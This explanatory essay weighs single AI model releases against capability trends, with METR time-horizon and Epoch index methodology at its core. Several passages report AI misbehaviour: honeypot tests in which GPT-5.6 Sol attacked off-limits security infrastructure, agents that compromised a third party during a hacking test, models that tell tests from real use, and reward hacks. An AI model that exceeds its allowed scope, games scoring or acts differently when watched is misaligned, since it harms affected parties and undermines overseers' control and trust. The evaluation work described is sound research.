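# Judging AI risk from one model release versus from the trend across generations

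## Model releases, capability trends and what each says about risk

AI developers release new models every few months. Each release is evidence about how capable AI has become and how fast it is improving, and both affect how much harm AI could do and how soon. People therefore revise their views of AI risk when a new flagship model appears, often within hours. How much should a flagship that looks weak or startling change those views, given the long record of earlier models?

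OpenAI's releases in the autumn of 2026 drew both reactions. When the company released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, its president, Greg Brockman, closed a press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Franzen, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, 2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. An updated model, GPT-6.2 Astra, followed on 17 November. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) described early testers' complaints that the model fell into unproductive loops, abandoned assignments and wrote confusing summaries. Two weeks later, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that in every completed run, the same model had broken into the hardest simulated company network the institute had built.

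Both accounts can be true because they concern different things. The testers wanted a model they could depend on for ordinary projects, and some may have used a version from before OpenAI's last few days of changes. The institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, tested whether the model could compromise a well-protected network without human help. It ran the model without its cyber safeguards and with no human defenders on the network, and a setup error gave the model extra starting access. The reviews alone would have lowered a reader's estimate of the danger, and the institute's findings alone would have raised it.

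### Releases, training and benchmarks

A release is a model or model version that a developer makes available or announces. Announcements count because developers sometimes describe a model months before the public can use it, or open it only to selected organisations. A model generation is the set of releases that share a major version number. Developers choose these numbers, so a generation does not represent a fixed amount of progress. Between September and November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra and two GPT-6.2 models, all within one generation.

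Developers build a model in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict text and other data from an enormous collection of examples. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with contributions from over 100 experts. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text at the end of this stage, so lower is better. Researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but it does not depend on the second stage, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026).

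That second stage includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics or programming, the reward can depend on correctness alone. Developers use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the effect of reasoning with a riddle about something that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube". A reasoning model compared a pencil, coffee beans and a candle with the clues and chose coffee beans.

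Bengio and colleagues found that since January 2025, improvements in AI models had come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after pretraining and from extra computing power when a model is used. A developer can therefore release a much better model without a much larger pretraining run, and people who watch only the size of training runs may miss the improvement.

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the top that it no longer separates them. When the research group Epoch AI compared three generations of OpenAI models, it found that most benchmarks on which GPT-3 achieved a meaningful score had saturated before GPT-5 came out. For example, OpenAI's o3 scored 93% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and o4-mini scored 99% on HumanEval, a programming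 test.

Comparing models over a long period requires a measure that stays useful for longer than any single benchmark. One such measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. Another is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Analysts can plot either measure against the models' release dates and fit a curve, called the trend line, through the points.

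### Three judgements about risk

A release can provide evidence about how dangerous the model is now, how soon more dangerous models will come, and whether the pace of progress has changed. The same evidence can be strong for one of these questions and weak for another.

Judging how dangerous a model is now requires testing that model. OpenAI's assessment of GPT-6 Astra is an example. The company's safety framework, its published rules linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards, has a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can, without human intervention, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a stated goal.

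OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra achieved a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious and more recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. During that test, Astra found and used two previously undisclosed flaws. In expert-led trials, it also built an attack that ran commands on a computer when the browser opened a file, and it gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

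A trend line could have led someone to expect a model like this around this time, but it could not have established that Astra had these abilities and that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell short of them. General scores are also a poor guide to particular dangers. GPT-6.2 Astra scored only 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work, according to company figures in Rojas (2026), *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*. A model that gains little on a general test can still cross a dangerous threshold, and a model exactly on the trend line can be the first to cross one.

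The second judgement, how soon more dangerous models will come, depends on how far the frontier (the best measured performance of any model to date) is from some dangerous level and how fast it is rising. Suppose a certain harm requires a time horizon of 160 hours and the best model has reached 20. The horizon must then double three times, which takes 18 months if each doubling takes six. If the next model reaches 25 hours straight away, about 2.7 doublings remain and the date comes about two months sooner. If the horizon is still 20 hours but doubles every four months, the date comes six months sooner. The new model updates the starting point, but estimating the speed requires the record of many models, so this judgement depends mostly on the trend.

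Comparing a model with its predecessors can also correct the impression left by its launch. Epoch AI judged the improvements from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5 both consistent with the longer trend, although GPT-5 disappointed many people when it was released in August 2025. Using measurements from the evaluation organisation METR, Epoch AI found that GPT-4's time horizon was 36 times that of GPT-3, and GPT-5's was 25 times that of GPT-4. The second increase was smaller but took less time, just under two and a half years compared with just under three. From GPT-3 to GPT-4, the time horizon doubled about 5.2 times, or roughly once every six and a half months. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, it doubled about 4.6 times, or once every six months and a little over.

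An extrapolation of this kind assumes that progress will continue at the same speed. Bengio and colleagues considered it plausible that progress up to 2030 could slow, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically, for instance if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. One release cannot settle the third judgement, whether the pace has changed. Suppose a model scores far above the trend line, a distance analysts call its residual. If the next few models fall back to the old line, the high score was probably due to measurement noise or a peculiarity of that model. If they stay above the old line by a constant amount, developers have made a one-time gain. The pace has increased only if the gap keeps widening. At launch, the data fit all three outcomes equally well. The same reasoning applies in reverse to a model that scores below the line.

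Release dates also depend partly on safety and business decisions. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its protections. Such a delay moves a model to the right on the chart, closer to the trend line or below it, without changing what the developer knows how to build.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, presents a statistical test for acceleration that looks for a single breakpoint, a date after which scores rise at a different rate. Epoch AI acknowledges that real accelerations might be more continuous. A gradual change has no clear starting date, so analysts may need a longer run of releases to distinguish it from noise.

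By late 2026 there was evidence from many models that the pace of improvement had risen. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months on largely software tasks. The doubling time between the earlier GPT generations was much longer, at about six months, although the tasks had also changed.

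The evidence from cybersecurity is striking but thinner. The Last Ones is the AI Security Institute's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. No model had finished it until Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so, as the institute announced in April. By December two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed at it in every attempt. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours. The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said a solution had been expected in 2027, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). These results are good evidence that capabilities advanced fast and that the forecast was too slow. They are weaker evidence for any particular rate of progress, because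 the two networks differ and solving a network doesn't show how much further a model could have gone.

### Capability, propensity and safeguards

All the measurements so far concern capability, which is what a model can do. Risk, which combines the probability and severity of a harm, also depends on the model's propensities, safeguards and setting. Propensity is what a model tends to do when it has both the ability and the opportunity. Safeguards are protective measures such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring its actions and restricting who may use it. On setting, Bengio and colleagues point out that a system with access to cloud computing has opportunities to copy itself that a customer service chatbot lacks.

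A model's capability, its propensity to misbehave and its resistance to jailbreaks can move in different directions from one model to the next, as they did with GPT-6 Astra. Astra's cyber capability was well above that of GPT-5.6 Sol. To measure propensity, OpenAI built "honeypot" tests based on an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which AI agents taking a hacking test had compromised a third party's systems. The honeypots gave a model very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving them. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went for the off-limits targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. On a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to trick a model into giving forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

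By these tests, the more capable model behaved better and was harder to misuse, but it was not necessarily safer. The 8.5% of requests that Astra did not refuse could matter more than the 41% that a weaker model did not refuse, because Astra can give more dangerous help. Refusals are also only one layer of protection, and OpenAI also uses filters and monitoring.

Evidence about a model's propensities is less secure than evidence about its capabilities. A model that builds a working attack has shown that it can, but one that behaves well in a test may still behave differently elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish test settings from real use.

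The same model can be released with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that the two products are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users. Mythos is for organisations that apply for access to do beneficial work in those fields. The two are a single point on a chart of underlying capability, but a stolen Mythos account would be much more useful to an attacker than a Fable account.

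Trend lines mostly track capability. The ECI draws on 41 benchmarks, and Epoch AI compares it to an IQ test, as a summary of broad ability. The time horizon measures the length of tasks that models can finish, and pretraining loss measures how well they predict text. None of these measures whether a model tends to exceed its instructions or how well its safeguards hold. A comparable trend for propensity would require running the same tests on many generations of models, but developers often write new tests in response to new problems, as OpenAI did with its honeypots. Safeguards are even harder to track across generations because their strength can change on any day between releases, when a developer tightens a filter or a user finds a way around it. A capability trend can therefore help estimate when models will be able to cause a given harm, but estimating how likely that harm is requires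 separate evidence about behaviour and safeguards.

### Main releases, 2019 to 2026

GPT-2, which wrote passages of text, was first publicly announced nearly eight years before models that can break into a simulated company network unaided.

| Date | Release | Description |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | OpenAI's text generator, whose full version the company at first withheld over fears of misuse |
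| May 2020 | GPT-3 | A far larger successor that could pick up a task from a few examples |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI's next flagship, which scored well on many professional exams |
| September 2024 | o1 | OpenAI's first reasoning model, initially available as a preview |
| December 2024 | o3 | The successor to o1, which OpenAI released to the public in April 2025 |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | A reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that anyone could download |
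| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | A larger pretrained OpenAI model without o1's training in reasoning |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | An OpenAI flagship that combined quick answers with extended reasoning |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic's flagship at the end of 2025 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Its successor, less than three months later |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Anthropic model that first completed The Last Ones |
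| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | The first model that OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic's leading model, under two sets of safeguards |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI's leading model at the end of 2026 |

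## How precisely a single model can be measured

To find out how capable a model is, evaluators give it tasks, count its successes and fit a curve to the results. The time horizon they calculate depends on which tasks they chose, how long people took to complete them and what shape they assumed for the curve. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's flagship of February 2026, reasonable changes to these factors could halve the measured time horizon.

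### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon using about 170 tasks. METR later enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, grouped into 79 families of similar tasks. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes longer than 30 hours.

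METR first measures how long each task takes people. It pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to complete the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours. Some tasks are too long or too hard for METR to get good timings. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), reports that 29% of the tasks have an expert's estimate instead.

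The model then attempts each task several times, usually six to eight, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Reviewers check for reward hacks, where the model passed by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the work. According to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the process takes at least one to two weeks, and METR skips some releases. People who judge a model on launch day often have no time horizon for it.

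Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the time the task takes people and p is the model's predicted chance of passing. The function σ turns any number into a probability. METR's software searches for the values of h and β that make the observed passes and fails most probable. It gives less weight to each task in a large family, so twenty similar tasks do not count as twenty independent pieces of evidence.

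When a task's length t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and the predicted success rate is σ(0), or one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. Solving the equation for t gives the horizon for any success rate p as t = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β). For an 80% success rate, 1/p − 1 is 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h(1/4)^(1/β). A larger β makes the curve steeper and brings the 80% horizon closer to the 50% one.

For example, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The second is 0.18 of the first, and (1/4)^(1/β) equals 0.18 when β is about 0.81. With both parameters known, the curve gives a predicted success rate for any task length. GPT-5 should pass about 66% of one-hour tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks.

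The results are less smooth than the curve. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. In 83% of cases, all of a model's attempts at a task had the same result, whereas independent attempts would have agreed only about 60% of the time. Repeating a task therefore adds little information, and precision depends mainly on the number of different tasks.

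The horizon describes how difficult the tasks are for people, and a model usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than people do. The horizon also applies only to tasks like those in the suite. In a January 2026 note on the method's limitations, METR put horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times lower than those for software. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies the method to mathematical programming puzzles and treats the fitted horizons as summaries specific to one benchmark and one choice of human baseline.

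### The error around one model

METR estimates the error by bootstrapping. It draws a new set of task families at random from the existing ones, allowing repeats, then does the same for the tasks within each family and the attempts at each task. It fits the curve again to this new sample and repeats the procedure many times. The middle 95% of the resulting horizons is the confidence interval, which shows how much the estimated horizon depends on which tasks were in the suite.

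For the strongest models, the intervals are very wide.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (first estimate) | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 16 h or more | 8.5 to 55 h |

The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6 is more than 12 times the lower end, a difference of about 3.6 doublings. If the frontier time horizon doubles every four months, that is over a year of progress. According to METR's January note, the error had historically been about a factor of two in each direction, and it was unclear whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

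Two models can be compared somewhat more precisely than their separate intervals suggest. The same tasks tend to be hard for different models, so a suite that happens to be too easy raises both scores, and the error partly cancels out in the comparison. Even so, METR sees little point in asking whether a new model is just below the previous best, 10% above it or 20% above it.

### Why the newest model is the hardest to measure

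To locate a model's 50% horizon, METR needs shorter tasks that the model mostly passes and longer ones that it mostly fails. For GPT-4, whose horizon was about four minutes, the suite had plenty of both. By early 2026 the suite was nearly saturated. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, METR's Cotra (2026) counted 19 tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably.

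With so few failures on the longest tasks, the data hardly constrain the point where the curve falls to 50%. That point then depends heavily on the curve's slope, which depends partly on the model's results on much shorter tasks. In a March 2026 sensitivity study, METR counted every Opus 4.6 attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a pass. This made the model's record strictly better, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine.

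The cause is how the fitting procedure handles failures on easy tasks. A steep curve predicts almost certain success on these tasks, so even a few failures make the results very improbable under that curve, and the procedure produces a flatter one. A flatter curve also falls more slowly on long tasks, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. After METR removed the failures on short tasks, a steeper curve fitted better. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, while the 50% horizon shrank. Opus 4.6 was the only model METR tested whose 50% horizon fell substantially, probably because its horizon was closest to the length of the suite's longest tasks.

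METR had recently corrected a mistake with a similar effect. Its software had penalised large values of β (a form of regularisation), which made every curve slightly too flat. The correction on 3 March cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less.

The study also tested whether the results depended on the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, which a developer could have included in training. For most models, leaving these tasks out changed the 50% horizon by 5–10%, but for Opus 4.6 it cut the horizon by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop came from the suite's five tasks from RE-Bench, a benchmark of machine learning research. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the success rate rose from 0% to 100% on one of these tasks and from 50% or less to at least 86% on three others.

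Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench ones. These tasks are also optimisation problems, which Opus 4.6 is especially good at. METR suspected that the drop mostly showed how much a few tasks can affect one model's result. In that case neither figure is wrong, and a suite with a different share of optimisation problems would have produced another figure.

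The human times add further error. METR estimated that 80% of individual timings fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. METR has probably overestimated the lengths of many of the tasks with the longest recorded times, because extreme values in noisy data are often extreme partly by chance. This inflates the horizons of the strongest models. To estimate by how much, METR added extra noise to the task lengths, observed how the horizons changed and extrapolated back to zero noise. The table shows how the result for Opus 4.6 varied across these analyses.

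| Analysis | 50% time horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| All tasks, after the regularisation fix | 11 h 59 min |
| All attempts at tasks under 15 minutes counted as passes | about 9 h |
| Adjusted for noise in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min |

METR was very unsure about the noise adjustment and could not rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%. Most of the alternatives it tried lowered the horizons of recent models, but other corrections would raise them. METR ignores the times of people who fail a task, although a failure after many hours suggests that the task takes longer than the successful times imply. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that accounting for failed attempts raised horizons by 28–47%.

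Cotra did not take the 12-hour figure literally and relied more on the 14 long tasks the model solved. That count doesn't depend on the shape of a curve, although it does depend on estimated task lengths. It supports the looser claim that Opus 4.6 could sometimes do software work that would take a person more than a day, and that claim is enough for many judgements about risk.

The suite was even less able to measure the next model, the early version of Mythos Preview. When METR added that model to its results in May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The model's interval is narrower than the one for Opus 4.6, but that is weak evidence of a better measurement. Bootstrapping can only reuse tasks already in the suite, so anything above 30 hours is an extrapolation.

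Adding longer tasks helps, but people need days to complete them, and METR must pay for every attempt, including the failures. Cotra also doubted that the measure would stay meaningful for work lasting weeks or months. Such projects usually divide into parts that several people can do at once, so a "month-long" task may be a collection of shorter ones.

METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models did worse at work that requires judgement than at coding. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. A long time horizon on tasks that a program can check is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will do when success is harder to define.

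### How the Epoch Capabilities Index scores a model

Epoch AI's index needs no human timings and draws on benchmarks that already exist. Its method resembles item response theory, which designers of school tests use to estimate the ability of pupils and the difficulty of questions together. A pupil who answers hard questions correctly is probably able, and a question that able pupils get wrong is probably hard. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* applies the same reasoning to models and whole benchmarks:

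score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m and D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b. When the two are equal, the predicted score is 50%. The slope α_b determines how quickly scores on that benchmark rise as models improve. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the predicted scores closest to the actual scores.

The paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The method can still compare two models that have no benchmark in common, such as an old model tested only on easy benchmarks and a new one tested only on hard benchmarks, if a third model has scores on both sets.

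The scores alone do not determine the scale. All the predictions would stay the same if every capability and difficulty rose by the same amount, or if every slope doubled while every capability and difficulty halved. Epoch AI therefore chose one benchmark, a 2019 language test called WinoGrande, and set its difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1. The public index uses the same method but rescales the numbers to make them easier to read.

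On the paper's scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The formula predicts WinoGrande scores of about 83% and 93%. Another improvement of the same size would raise the score by only about four points, because the curve flattens near the top. The index handles this saturation by using harder benchmarks to separate stronger models.

The choice of benchmarks affects the result because models have different strengths. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a programming benchmark, but several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests how well a model can work out where a picture was taken. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Adding more programming benchmarks would therefore tend to raise Claude's score relative to Gemini's, even if neither model had changed.

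Splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty roughly doubles the weight of its questions. Epoch AI thinks that the method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest and hardest benchmarks, because most models score close to zero on them, where the curve is nearly flat. Many of the scores also come from outside sources, which may have given different models different tools or instructions.

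To reduce the error, the paper left out any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. A new release may pass that threshold with only a few results, and its score can shift as more arrive.

The differences between leading models are small compared with these problems. The top ten models in the paper were within about 0.2 units of each other, which is four or five months of progress at the frontier's rate of 0.55 units a year. The paper also relates capability (C) to METR's time horizon, in minutes, with the formula horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58). For GPT-5, the formula gives about three hours, compared with METR's 2 hours 17 minutes. Under this formula, an increase of 0.19 units doubles the time horizon.

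Even a perfectly precise score would not show how much a model has improved. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size like degrees Celsius. A model can gain twice as many points as its predecessor did without having improved twice as much.

Nguyen and Fithian found that in METR's data, tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI models than tasks that take two minutes, while outside that range difficulty rose steadily with length. Increasing the time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both increases are tenfold and look identical on METR's chart. When Nguyen and Fithian allowed for this, the estimates for some models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes moved outside METR's original 95% intervals. The estimates for the strongest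 models hardly changed, but difficulty could also level off or rise sharply among tasks longer than those in the suite.

### Why METR puts more weight on the slope

Critics have objected that METR's results for leading models depend on very few tasks. In the original suite, just 14 tasks took people between one and four hours, the range that contained the best models' horizons for much of 2025. Passing one or two more could noticeably raise a model's horizon. Many tasks also had public descriptions, so a developer could improve its results by training on similar problems, even unintentionally.

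METR accepts much of this. In its January note, it calls the shortage of long tasks a growing problem and says that many people overstate the precision of its measurements. It replies that the research was mainly meant to estimate the slope of the long-run trend, which it considers more important than the exact horizon of any one model.

The slope of the trend is less sensitive to measurement error than a single model's horizon. With one doubling every six and a half months, the frontier doubles about 11 times in six years. If the final model's measured horizon is twice as high as it should be, an analyst who compares only the first and last models will count about 12 doublings and calculate a doubling time of six months. The 100% error in one model's horizon changes the doubling time by roughly 8%, and fitting a line through all the models would usually reduce the effect further. In ErnestScribbler's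 reanalysis, a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people moved individual horizons by a factor of 2.3, but no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%.

Errors that grow with task length can still distort the slope. METR has no human timings for most of its longer tasks. If its estimates for them are consistently too high or too low, it may have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025. ErnestScribbler also worried that METR may have assigned stronger professionals to the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are.

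METR's reply is also little help to someone judging a new release, who needs the value for one model. Opus 4.6 came out about two and a half months after Opus 4.5, whose horizon was about five hours. If Opus 4.6's horizon was 12 hours, the frontier had been doubling every two months, far faster than before. If it was 7 hours 11 minutes, the figure for private tasks, the doubling time was nearly five months, which would not have been surprising. The five RE-Bench tasks account for most of the difference between the two estimates.

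## Choosing the trend line to compare a release with

Whether a new model is ahead of the trend depends on how the analyst draws the trend. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a time horizon of one hour on METR's enlarged task suite. Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, reached 5 hours 20 minutes. In its January revision, METR (2026) estimated that the frontier time horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Extending these rates from Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives expected horizons for Opus 4.5 of about 2.6, 4.2 and 8.5 hours. Opus 4.5 was therefore far ahead of the trend since 2019, slightly ahead of the trend since 2023 and well behind the trend since 2024.

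Those three lines differ mainly in their start date. An analyst must also choose which models to include, what to measure and what kind of curve to fit.

### Which models to include

METR and Epoch AI have usually fitted their trends to models that scored higher than every earlier release. This suits many questions about risk, because the most capable model can usually do the most harm. But it leaves out every release that failed to set a record. If developers released five flagships in a row that failed to do so, the fitted line would not move until someone set a new record.

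Using only record scores for the trend line also favours lucky measurements. Suppose ten models are equally capable and each measured horizon has an independent error of up to a factor of two either way. The highest measurement will typically be about 1.7 times too high, and it is the one that enters the trend. As developers release more models, the highest score is likely to be luckier, which makes the line slightly too steep.

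A trend line that includes every numbered flagship model, whether or not it set a record, also captures the disappointing releases. But developers choose the version numbers, so a company that saves new numbers for big improvements will seem to advance in larger steps than one that uses them freely.

More frequent releases can also look like faster progress. Suppose a developer improves its best internal model by 12 points a year and releases it once a year. The public frontier is then six months out of date on average, or six points behind. If the developer switches to monthly releases, the average gap shrinks to half a point. The public frontier gains an extra 5.5 points during the switch, even though the developer's research has not sped up. Analysts can reduce this effect by drawing a sloping line between successive records instead of a flat line from each record to the next.

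A trend across all developers shows what the best AI can do, while one company's models give better evidence about that company's pace. The choice of models matters even within one company. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) recounts METR's finding that Anthropic's progress was about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's chart with only public models, only Opus models, and only Anthropic's largest model family at each date. The scores also fit a jump when the large Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. If that fit is right, part of the apparent acceleration was a one-time gain.

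Gaps in testing have a similar effect. METR names Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent releases without a time horizon. If one of them would have set a record, the chart will show the advance later than it happened.

### When to start

A long window makes the slope steadier. If the last model's horizon is measured at twice its true value, a doubling time estimated over six years hardly changes, but one estimated over ten months changes a lot. A frontier that doubles every four months doubles 2.5 times in ten months. The error raises that count to 3.5, which cuts the estimated doubling time to under three months.

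But a trend line fitted over a long period is slow to show a change. Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* compares o3, Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with the seven-month line and finds all four ahead of it by one to three months. If each model had an even chance of falling above or below the line, all four would fall above it one time in 16. This would happen more often among record-setting models, because a model below the line is less likely to set a record. The run was a reason to suspect that the line was too shallow, but it could not establish a new rate.

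In January 2026 Cotra had to choose between the long-run trend and the faster recent one to forecast the time horizon of frontier models at the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Because growth might have sped up, Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40. Opus 4.6 was measured at about 12 hours in February, and by early March Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative. In November Kinniment and colleagues put the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. The different tasks make the comparison inexact, but the January forecast turned out better than it had looked in March.

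### What to measure

Scores on any single benchmark level off once models saturate it, even if AI keeps improving. Time horizons and the ECI avoid that limit. Each fixed gain in ECI multiplies the time horizon by the same factor, so a straight line on an ECI chart and an exponential curve on a time-horizon chart can describe the same progress.

Neither scale has units of constant size, as Lewis argued about capability measures in general, and this complicates any claim of acceleration. From GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the frontier horizon rose from about four minutes to an hour. Much of that rise was in the range of two to 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. The time-horizon chart therefore probably overstates progress in 2023 and 2024 relative to later progress. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the measured horizons grew exponentially.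 Their model does not use release dates, so they did not build the pattern over time into it.

A larger disagreement is about which tasks matter. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark trends with data from OpenAI and Google on their internal AI use. Naam converted ECI scores into time horizons at an 80% success rate, which gave a frontier horizon of 26.7 hours for 1 September 2026. That was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own work, which implies an estimate of about 12 minutes. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than benchmark extrapolations predicted.

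The difference in level is large enough to matter even if the conversion from ECI is rough. Company work is messier than benchmark tasks, and some critics Naam answers objected that the work includes impossible tasks, which would lower the internal horizon. The evidence on growth is weaker because it covers only four months. A benchmark trend is still a fair standard for comparing a new model with earlier ones on well-defined tasks, but it does not establish how fast AI is improving at the work people give it.

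### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

With so many choices, an analyst could pick the combination that gives the answer they prefer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) guards against this by trying many combinations and checking whether the conclusion holds across them.

The study used four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, and two indices that Epoch AI built for the purpose with the method behind the ECI. One index combined questions from several mathematics benchmarks, including MATH Level 5, FrontierMath and practice papers for a school competition. The other used WeirdML V2, in which models write machine learning code.

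Epoch AI prepared the data for each measure in four ways. One version used only models that set a record, and another used numbered flagship models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two were daily series of the best score to date, one flat between records and one sloping. Epoch AI then fitted eight curves to each version.

| Curve | Assumption about the rate of progress |
|---|---|
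| Global linear | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Constant within each group, with separate lines for reasoning models and other models |
| Piecewise linear | Constant, or with one change at a date chosen by the software |
| Log-augmented linear | Rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | Rises as a power of the time elapsed |
| Exponential | Rises by the same percentage each year |
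| Hyperbolic | Becomes infinite at a finite date |

For the METR data, these curves describe the logarithm of the horizon. The global linear curve therefore means that the horizon itself grows exponentially, and the exponential curve means that its doubling time keeps shrinking.

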